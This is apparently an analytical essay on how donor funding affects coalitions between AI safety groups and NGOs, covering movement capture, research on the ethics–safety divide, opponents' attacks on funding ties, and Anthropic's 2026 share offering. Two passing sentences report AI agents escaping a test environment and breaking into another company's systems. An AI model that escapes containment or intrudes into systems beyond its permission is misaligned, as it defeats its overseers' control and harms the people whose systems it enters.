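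It is unclear how much the letter distracted anyone. The European AI & Society Fund interviewed 11 European foundations that spring and found that ChatGPT and media excitement were helping to persuade them to fund work on AI's effects on society. This small sample cannot rule out distraction elsewhere, but it suggests that public alarm about AI can bring money to groups working on present harms.

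### Movement capture

Progressive organisations had reason to worry about donors' influence long before AI safety groups had much money. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis uses the term "movement capture" to describe private funders using their influence to shape the agenda of vulnerable civil rights organisations. Her example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence in the 1910s and 1920s.

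Charles Garland, a young American who disapproved of inherited wealth, refused about $1 million from his father's estate until Roger Baldwin, the founder of the ACLU, persuaded him to accept it and put it into a fund for radical causes. Garland told the fund's directors not to use the money to control anyone's policy, and at first they only responded to applications. In 1922 and 1923 they gave the NAACP $3,365.50 to publicise a federal bill against lynching.

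In May 1929 the directors stopped taking applications and began to design projects themselves. James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP and the only African American on the fund's board, had advised them in 1924 to put the campaign against lynching first. Help for black schools was the last of his five proposals. But the plan the board approved in 1930, by six votes to five, left out lynching and offered the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing.

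Letters between the two organisations show how this happened. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, scolded Walter White of the NAACP for being slow to send a proposal. White replied that he would supply whatever Ernst wanted if Ernst would say what it was. He eventually sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions, adding that he had "no pride of authorship". When the Depression shrank the fund, the lawyers cut the programme further, until only education was left.

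Francis also counted the subjects that the NAACP's board discussed from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the most discussed subject every year until 1931, and then education rose sharply. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP and nobody had given it as much as $1,000. Francis argues that funders have most power over organisations such as the NAACP that are young or short of money and have no other funders to turn to.

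Other scholars think the NAACP was making a sensible choice in order to survive. Francis accepts that this explains part of what happened, but says it overlooks how little freedom black leaders had to refuse white funders. Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, complicates her account by reporting that the NAACP received barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000 and that the lawsuits took about 3% of the fund's spending. NAACP lawyers then continued the campaign for a quarter of a century, until the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954.

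Such a small grant makes it harder to believe that money alone kept the NAACP working on schools for so long. It doesn't refute Francis, because an organisation may keep a programme that a donor started. Francis and Witt disagreed publicly in an exchange entitled "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?", which Legal History Blog announced in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020).

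The idea reached activists that summer, as new money arrived for racial justice. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) asked whether the money would build grassroots leadership or steer the movement towards marginal reforms. In an essay for organisers, Francis and Erica Kohl-Arenas gave the example of California's farmworkers, whose movement had relied on members' monthly dues and at first refused outside funding. An American NGO's staff could easily have come across this history before any AI safety group contacted them.

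For an established NGO, the risk is greatest when it takes a partner's money. A digital rights group might have one AI lawyer and a grant that ends in six months when an AI safety donor offers two years' salary for work on catastrophic risk. If the group accepts, the lawyer could be left with one day a week for its case against facial recognition, even though nobody told the group to drop it. Many European groups are in a similar position. The European AI & Society Fund found that few organisations worked on AI and that those that did were financially precarious. Many of its grantees expected to cut back or end that work unless they found further funding.

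A shared letter gives a donor no such leverage over an NGO. Capture could still matter if donors already controlled the AI safety group's agenda, because the group would then have little freedom to compromise with a partner. This concern is more serious for small groups that must reapply to the same donors every year or two than for FLI.

### Money, ideas and representation

If donors are the barrier, NGOs should give money as their reason for staying away. The table sorts the reasons in the three texts.

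| Text | Money | Ideas | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI & Society Fund | Musk's foundation largely funds FLI; technology donors keep more control than traditional foundations | Silicon Valley money has helped to drive the talk of existential risk | Policymakers may mistake FLI's view for civil society's |
| Müller and Spielkamp | Longtermism and effective altruism have outsized resources | Determinism, false precision and an illusion of neutrality | Citizens and affected communities should help to decide what AI is for |
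| Gebru and colleagues | Nothing about FLI's donors | Hype, longtermism and neglect of present harms | The people most affected should have a say |

Money is prominent only in the fund's review, where it supports a complaint about representation. The fund is a grantmaker, so it would not normally decide whether to join a campaign. AlgorithmWatch is the kind of established NGO that AI safety groups might approach, and most of its paper is about ideas rather than money.

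None of the three was responding to an offer to work together. Gebru and her co-authors came closest, since they praised parts of a proposal but rejected it as a whole, though they objected to its ideas and omissions.

Critics may keep quiet about money because disputing a philosophy is more respectable than complaining about a rival's bigger budget, and because an organisation that depends on grants may not want to annoy donors. But AlgorithmWatch and the fund both named FLI or Open Philanthropy in public, so fear of donors did not silence them entirely.

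### What researchers have measured

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give some idea of how typical these complaints are in *Views on AI aren't binary*, which collects the grievances of the AI ethics and AI safety camps from published articles, letters and social media. They did not measure how common the grievances are, and they warn that they are describing stereotypes. They group the ethics side's complaints under five headings: weak evidence, a narrow and privileged membership, failures of integrity, an imbalance of resources, and dismissive treatment of ethics researchers. Only the complaint about resources is mainly about money, though the integrity complaints include conflicts of interest. Some people on the safety side deny that there is an imbalance of resources.

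Bristow and colleagues trace many of the quarrels to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually build AI agents that people cannot control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. Anyone who holds the second view will consider large spending on the problem a waste, whoever funds it. Bristow and colleagues also found, however, that the two sides support many of the same policies and agree that technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously.

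Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among 4,564 researchers with at least two papers each, and found that most co-authors come from the same camp. The share of links within a camp rose from 83.1% to 85.8% when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7% when they removed 400. Yet 51% of the researchers had used keywords from both fields. A few words are enough to be counted in that 51%, but the figure suggests that the subjects overlap more than the researchers' social circles do.

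The newest study looked at whether papers engage with the other side's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored nearly all of them from 1 to 4 on how directly they addressed the other field, and again on how far they combined the two fields' concerns. The researchers used the scores to divide the papers into four groups:

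| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not seriously engage with it | 95.4% of the total |
| Sets both fields' concerns side by side without real debate | 72 |
| Combines them while facing the disagreements | 59 |
| Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to try to discredit the other side, but few papers in either field did so (1.48% and 0.34%). Outright rejection was rare even in the 163 papers that engaged with the other field. Of the 1,254 recorded discussions of a particular risk or remedy, only 1.36% contested it. The two fields are therefore usually indifferent to each other.

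These results depend on the model's scores. The two researchers scored 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores, so the final level of agreement is not a fully independent check. The researchers studied academic papers, and an NGO's campaign staff may be angrier or friendlier than academics are in print.

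Most importantly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine funding. They acknowledge that private money, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of open confrontation, and they leave funding as a question for later research. None of these three studies shows whether donors keep the two sides apart. A researcher could compare the funders acknowledged in hostile papers with those acknowledged in other papers, but with only 32 hostile papers the results would be uncertain. The comparison would also include Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own study, since Kasirzadeh works partly for Google DeepMind and received money from Schmidt Sciences.

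### The same views without rich backers

If FLI had no donors but its staff held the same opinions, Müller and Spielkamp's philosophical criticisms would still apply, because multiplying a guess by a trillion is equally unsound whoever funds the work. Gebru and her co-authors could also have published almost the same statement, since they never mentioned FLI's donors.

The worry about representation would shrink. An unpaid FLI could not send staff to every policy forum in Brussels, and officials would be less likely to mistake it for the voice of civil society. But some of the worry would remain, because an open letter costs little to publish. FLI's letter attracted attention partly because famous people such as Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, and Bristow and colleagues report that it eventually gathered over 30,000 signatures.

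Without the funding, NGOs would also have less reason to publish an objection, since they do not usually write position papers against philosophies unknown in government. Money can therefore explain why NGOs consider these ideas worth criticizing, even when their criticism is not about money.

The European AI & Society Fund exempted Luminate and the Omidyar Network from one of its criticisms of technology philanthropy because they worked with established European foundations. Luminate, funded by Omidyar's eBay fortune, was one of the most important funders of the European fund's grantees. JUSTICE and Foxglove received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of which came from Tallinn. These organisations evidently had no general objection to money from technology fortunes when it supported their own priorities.

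If this is right, an AI safety group would gain more from changing what it asks for than from finding new donors. A bill that dealt with both discrimination and catastrophic risk would partly answer the objection about ideas, and giving affected groups a real share in drafting it would partly answer the objection about representation. An NGO that thinks living founders have too much control over their foundations could still object to the donors.

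### Replies to the objection

AI safety groups can answer that established NGOs also depend on a few rich foundations. The European AI & Society Fund reported that its grantees relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, the Bosch foundation and Luminate, especially for core funding. Several grantees were anxious because some of these foundations were rethinking their strategies. In the United States, foundations made a big push into technology and society around 2017 and another after the racial justice protests of 2020, when several began funding work on AI bias. By 2023, an expert at the MacArthur Foundation thought this interest was already fading.

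Decisions inside these foundations can also depend on one person rather than on the people most affected. The fund found that a foundation usually took up AI because one programme manager or trustee championed it. In one foundation, a programme manager wanted to fund work on AI-driven extremism among young migrants but did not expect to persuade the leadership.

This reply shows that the objection applies to both sides, but not that it applies equally. An NGO funded by six foundations can risk offending one of them. A traditional foundation also has a board and a programme that will probably outlast any one person's enthusiasm, while Moskovitz and Tuna could leave a field because they lost interest. But the difference is one of degree, and an NGO that relies on two foundations is in much the same position as a group that relies on Coefficient Giving.

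A second reply is that donors found existing arguments convincing and funded people who already accepted them. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of the argument about extinction before Moskovitz, Tallinn or Buterin gave the field large sums. FLI's founders also held their views before Buterin's gift.

Much of the funding probably went to people who already held their views, but donors can set an agenda without inventing any ideas. Johnson's 1924 list already included schools, but he put them last, and the Garland Fund made them the centre of the programme. Similarly, a donor who chooses among honest applicants decides which of them can afford to work full-time, and after ten years one set of concerns may have far more experts than another. Roytburg and Miller describe effective altruism as a heavy influence on the direction of AI safety research, although they did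 not measure that influence.

The third reply is that fear of an AI catastrophe has spread well beyond the people these donors pay. Thousands of the pause letter's signatories had no connection with FLI, although PC Gamer noted that a few early signatures were fake and that FLI then began to verify new ones. Labour unions have since joined a declaration that FLI promoted, and AlgorithmWatch criticises longtermism but says it takes long-term risks seriously. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors called "powerful digital minds" imaginary, which is harder to defend now that AI is much more capable. In 2026, for example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to read more than 3,500 research papers.

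An NGO can become concerned about AI for its own reasons and decide for itself what to do. Its members may worry about their jobs or their children, and few will have heard of effective altruism. However, the fact that many people share this concern does not show that the concern arose without donors' influence. Donors paid for research, fellowships and publicity for years before the unions signed anything.

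## How opponents of AI regulation use funding ties

Opponents of AI regulation can look up who funds an AI safety group, publish the names, and describe the donors in ways that put off the supporters of the group's partners. The partners then have to spend time explaining themselves. An attack can also deter NGOs it doesn't mention if they are still deciding whether to join, because they can see the trouble that joining would bring.

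The damage from a funding tie depends on how a particular audience sees the donor. Suppose a teachers' union signs a letter with Encode. If a newspaper calls Encode a front for effective altruists, most of the union's members will not know what that means, but many will be angry if it calls Encode a front for Elon Musk. Listeners of a conservative radio host in the same coalition might forgive a tie to Musk but not one to a donor to the Democrats.

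### Paid fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published an early exposé, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring AI developers to have a licence.

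Politico documented the grants and the fellows' placements in Congress, and a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries. The claim that the fellows were steering Congress towards the risk of extinction and away from bias, misinformation and privacy was an inference. Two of the offices played down their fellows' part in AI policy. Senator Todd Young's fellow focused on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law about computer chips.

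Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying it valued ideological diversity. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that financial interests motivated its donors or grantees.

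In Politico's coverage of the network, Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that talk of catastrophe would crowd out rules on the harm AI was already doing. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog NGO, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. These three were the main critics in the coverage, and none of them opposed AI regulation. A progressive NGO could dismiss an attack from a venture capitalist more easily than a warning from them.

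The article also describes an approach to a possible ally that went badly. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, which funds many established NGOs, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy had just given RAND, a think tank, $5.5 million for work on AI risk. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final, but Politico already had the email, and an attempt to consult a progressive funder looked like a secret plan.

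### California's SB 1047

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, raised the subject of funding. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to test it for catastrophic dangers. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, saw a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, some of them funded by Tallinn, and dismissed it with the words "EA just doing EA things".

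The funding was real, and Open Philanthropy also supported the Center for AI Safety, whose director backed the bill. Tan inferred that the bill's support came from its backers' donors, which let him avoid discussing what the bill said. Wiener called the bill a light-touch safety measure. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said the group had tried to stick to very reasonable issues and had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

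The effective altruism label probably did little damage here. The state senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and prominent critics such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng objected to what the bill would do rather than to its funding. Some venture capital firms also spread a rumour that it would send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution called this a misrepresentation, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he had several stronger objections available than Tallinn's grants.

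### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, to ask who was funding its critics. It sent them as part of a lawsuit Musk had brought to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas. They included Encode, FLI and the Midas Project, but also Ekō, which campaigns against large companies, and the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder.

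OpenAI asked the Midas Project for every source of its funding, with dates and amounts, and for its documents about OpenAI's governance. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder and only employee, said it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so any money from Musk that year would have been less than that (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*).

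OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case and Musk had been FLI's first big donor a decade earlier. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the groups' opposition raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he was also looking for ties to competitors.

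But groups can oppose the same restructuring without sharing a funder. Ekō raises over 70% of its money from small online donations and had campaigned for Musk's removal from the Trump administration. It had told OpenAI about its funding and its campaigns against Musk before the subpoena arrived, according to Belanger (2025) in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics—who also hate Musk*. The San Francisco Foundation had also told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

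One litigator thought OpenAI was sincerely looking for a connection to Musk, because it had asked only for documents when it could have made Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, answer questions under oath for a day. But OpenAI also wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had worked on, and those have no obvious bearing on Musk's money. In August a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission for such requests after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for.

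Small groups had to spend money and time on the subpoenas, whether or not their supporters believed the accusation. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, and at least one said the dispute was the reason. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

Some established organisations publicly stood by the critics. OpenAI had not subpoenaed Public Citizen at that point, but its co-president, Robert Weissman, told NBC that the company's behaviour was "100 percent intended to intimidate". The San Francisco Foundation also kept criticising OpenAI. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, complains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* that OpenAI's charity and its business are too entangled for independent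 decisions. But many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation.

Critics then used funding ties to question press coverage. The NBC reporter who covered the subpoenas held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at major newsrooms with money from Open Philanthropy, FLI and other donors. NBC disclosed the reporter's link to FLI in its story. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* documented the funding and concluded that it shaped the news. Its main evidence was that the fellows often wrote about AI's dangers. Tarbell replied that neither it nor its donors had any control over the stories.

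### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, and called the groups they funded the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks took the sum from Weiss-Blatt's research on AI safety funding. As evidence of the spending's effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

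The grants exist, but the poll cannot show whether they affected public opinion. China and the United States differ in many ways besides philanthropy, and Americans might distrust AI just as much if Moskovitz had spent his money on something else. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that people were mostly worried about cheating, bias and job losses, not the risks the billionaires talk about. If the donors did fund a propaganda campaign, by late 2025 it had not made their main concerns the public's main concerns.

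### The campaign of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that soon neared 200 million views. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Within days a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Forlini reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to strong-arm the military. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

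In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) report on a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and hypothetical future people before the living. The adviser also named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, as builders of the movement's network.

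Some of this has a factual basis. Daniela Amodei's husband used to run Open Philanthropy, and some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare. But the memo did not directly connect Amodei with the list of beliefs that conservatives would dislike, and left readers to make the connection. Both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists. In the movement's reply, which eNCA carried, Robinson said that more of the money has gone to global health. That answers the complaint about neglecting the living, but it tends to confirm the complaint about foreigners.

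Other attacks had little to do with donors. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, partly because its chief executive had advocated open borders. The foundation also noted that some AI safety experts had previously worked against disinformation, and it likened the whole field to a "censorship industry". Someone's opinion on immigration may be enough to make a Republican office cancel a meeting, even though it doesn't show whether their tests are accurate.

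The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed accusation on 29 October. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. He focused mainly on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. The nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards had helped organise the letter.

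Wang documented personal and financial links. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Another, Steven Adler, had donated to a political fund that gets most of its money from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. Encode's supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

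These links show that the organisers knew people in effective altruism and shared some of its donors, but they do not show a plan. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after the Future Fund closed, and Adler's donation shows only that he and Anthropic liked the same candidates. Wang also noted that a congressman introduced an AI bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken out of their test environment, but a politician can react that fast to alarming news without help. The groups had not hidden much either, since the letter credited both of them and Encode lists its financial supporters on its website.

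### Who spread the attacks

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project then examined the attackers' own connections in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. In one, the accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult"; in others, they linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and they rose sharply just afterwards.

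Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. These included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation. The fund started with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). But Johnston found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties too, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

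He conceded that many groups warning about AI are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he complained that the attackers were running the same sort of well-funded campaign they accused others of running. His concession is fair, especially since, by Gage's count, funds on the safety and populist side spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side.

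Johnston has an interest in the answer, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him and his group had received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He searched for accounts that were already making these arguments, so he could not measure what share of all criticism of AI safety came from industry. A burst of similar posts after a famous resignation is weak evidence of coordination, as is a burst of similar bills after an AI accident. Both he and Wang traced real funding but had to guess how much it explained.

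### Conservative partners

The clearest attempt to separate an AI safety group from its partners was The Dossier's attack on Humans First, which was aimed at conservatives. Humans First presents itself as a nonpartisan movement of ordinary people, and Joe Allen, an associate of the broadcaster Steve Bannon, helped to found it. The Dossier reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It concluded that Humans First was a vehicle for left-wing censorship, although that does not follow from who incorporated the group.

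An attack like this is likely to hurt conservatives more than progressives. Allen and Bannon have followers who distrust Bay Area philanthropists, so the claim that such people are behind the group gives those followers reason to doubt the two men's judgement as well as the group's honesty. One reader commented that Glenn Beck, who had signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, should be ashamed of falling for a trap. Even The Dossier conceded that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine.

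There is little sign that the tactic worked. According to The Dossier, Humans First now calls Allen a senior fellow instead of a co-founder, but he stayed with the group and Bannon kept promoting it. Their side of the movement had its own reasons to be involved. *AI vs MAGA* recounts how Bannon and another Trump ally persuaded Republicans in 2025 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes alarm at chatbots that harm children, a concern that doesn't depend on Moskovitz's support.

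Lovely gives another reason to doubt that such labels work. When Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many people on the right said they disliked him but he was right. Lovely argues that supporting a popular cause improves the supporter's reputation without making the cause less popular. But this anecdote is about people on social media, who risk nothing by agreeing with Sanders, unlike a Republican candidate who needs donors.

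### Progressive NGOs

Progressive NGOs have less to fear from the Trump administration's abuse, and a quarrel with OpenAI may even help them with their members. Public Citizen's supporters expect it to stand up to large companies, as Weissman did when he defended the subpoenaed groups. The subpoenas also put AI safety groups and progressive organisations on the same side of a dispute and gave them a reason to share information.

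The coverage of these episodes doesn't name any NGO that left a coalition because of them. Quiet exits would have gone unreported, though, and the leaders who asked Zeff for anonymity were plainly worried. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought OpenAI wanted to discourage other nonprofits from speaking out. If it succeeded, that was probably because legal bills and insurance frighten small NGOs regardless of their politics.

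Criticism from the left is more likely to embarrass these NGOs. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the progressive magazine The New Republic in October 2026, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Curi and Caputo quoted a Democratic donor who called effective altruists' beliefs crazy and dangerous, though this donor had invested in an AI company. According to Gage, the union-backed fund Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". The fund is targeting candidates who take the industry's money, but if it succeeds, progressive partners could start to apply the same test to AI safety groups with donors from Anthropic.

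### Public concern during the campaign

Forlini reported that public hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The campaign may have had nothing to do with this, since Coxon's resignation and the company leaders' warnings came at the same time and would have alarmed people even without the Pentagon's posts.

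The poll also doesn't show how organisations will behave. Public fear makes AI a more attractive issue for an NGO, but its director and board decide whether to join a coalition, and they also have to consider their funders, their lawyers and the next election. Forlini mentions a worry that the attacks could destroy the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. That agreement could collapse among politicians and lobby groups even while most voters remained afraid of AI.

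People who share a fear may also do little about it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and rated their willingness to act. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped it. An NGO with members in that town would have good reason to campaign on AI but might not need an AI safety group's help.

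## Money from AI companies and their staff

Anthropic shares might lose value when governments restrict AI, unlike the cryptocurrency that Buterin gave FLI in 2021. If a campaign persuades a government to limit how fast companies train new models, investors may decide that Anthropic is worth less. Anyone who had planned to give its shares away would then have less to give, so a successful campaign could leave both the donor and the group waiting for the donation with less money.

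This problem also affects the older fortunes to some extent. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Chen suspects that his and Tallinn's wealth is now heavily exposed to AI shares. But both men first made their money elsewhere, while many of Anthropic's staff became rich only through the company's shares.

### The November 2026 share offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways money from Anthropic could reach charities.

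Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. That baseline is reportedly the offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people as possible uses. It rules out spending the fund's Anthropic shares on lobbying or political giving.

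Anthropic's staff can also pledge their own shares, and about half do. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each one a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add about $53 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the offer price a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

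The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to $87.64 by their third day of trading. By 4 December they traded about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The table scales the estimates to the offer price and to $120, roughly the December price.

| Source of the shares | Value at $83 | Value at $120 | When charities might get the money |
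|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $102bn | No timetable |
| Staff pledges | $20bn | $29bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company's match | $46bn | $67bn | Depends on staff pledges |
| Founders' pledge | $112bn | $162bn | Founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, and can withdraw the pledge |

### How much could reach AI safety groups

Nobody can yet say how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders have not chosen recipients. Staff may put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and recommend grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years.

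Charities working on other causes also hope for a share of the money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand. A charity that funds research on wild animals' welfare also expects new donors. According to the Treasury secretary, at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children.

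At the offer price, staff pledges and the company's match come to about $66 billion. Even 1% of that, $660 million, would be nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by 2024. If the new donors gave AI safety the same 12% share that Open Philanthropy did, it would receive about $7.9 billion. But there is no strong reason to expect the same share. People who build AI may worry about it more than Moskovitz did, or they may think Anthropic's own research already covers the problem.

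Coefficient Giving is planning for this money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in September that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan noted that this was a modelled projection, not a commitment. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell already reflected an expectation of "considerably more future funding", and Berger has said that the organisation might grow a lot, partly to spend faster.

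The listings matter more to Coefficient Giving's growth than to its survival. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, all before Anthropic went public. But Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant came before Anthropic's share offering, so her warning applies better to any later grants.

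Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. The move reduces their own conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit pays for grants, its grantees will still stand to gain when Anthropic's shares rise in value.

### One grantee's budget

Suppose a small AI safety group receives $500,000 a year from ordinary donors. An Anthropic engineer has promised it 2,500 shares when the restrictions on selling end, and the company will add 7,500. The group's expected income for the year is:

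$500,000 + (10,000 × the share price).

| Share price | Value of the shares | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the offer price) | $415,000 | $915,000 |
| $83 (offer price) | $830,000 | $1,330,000 |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $876,400 | $1,376,400 |
| $120 (about the price on 4 December) | $1,200,000 | $1,700,000 |

At the offer price, the shares provide 62% of the group's income. If the price halves, total income falls by 31%, and a group that had hired thirteen people at $100,000 each would have to lay off four of them. The group could sell donated shares as soon as they arrived, as EFF does, but it can't sell shares that the engineer still holds. It would be sensible to wait until the group has the cash before hiring anyone.

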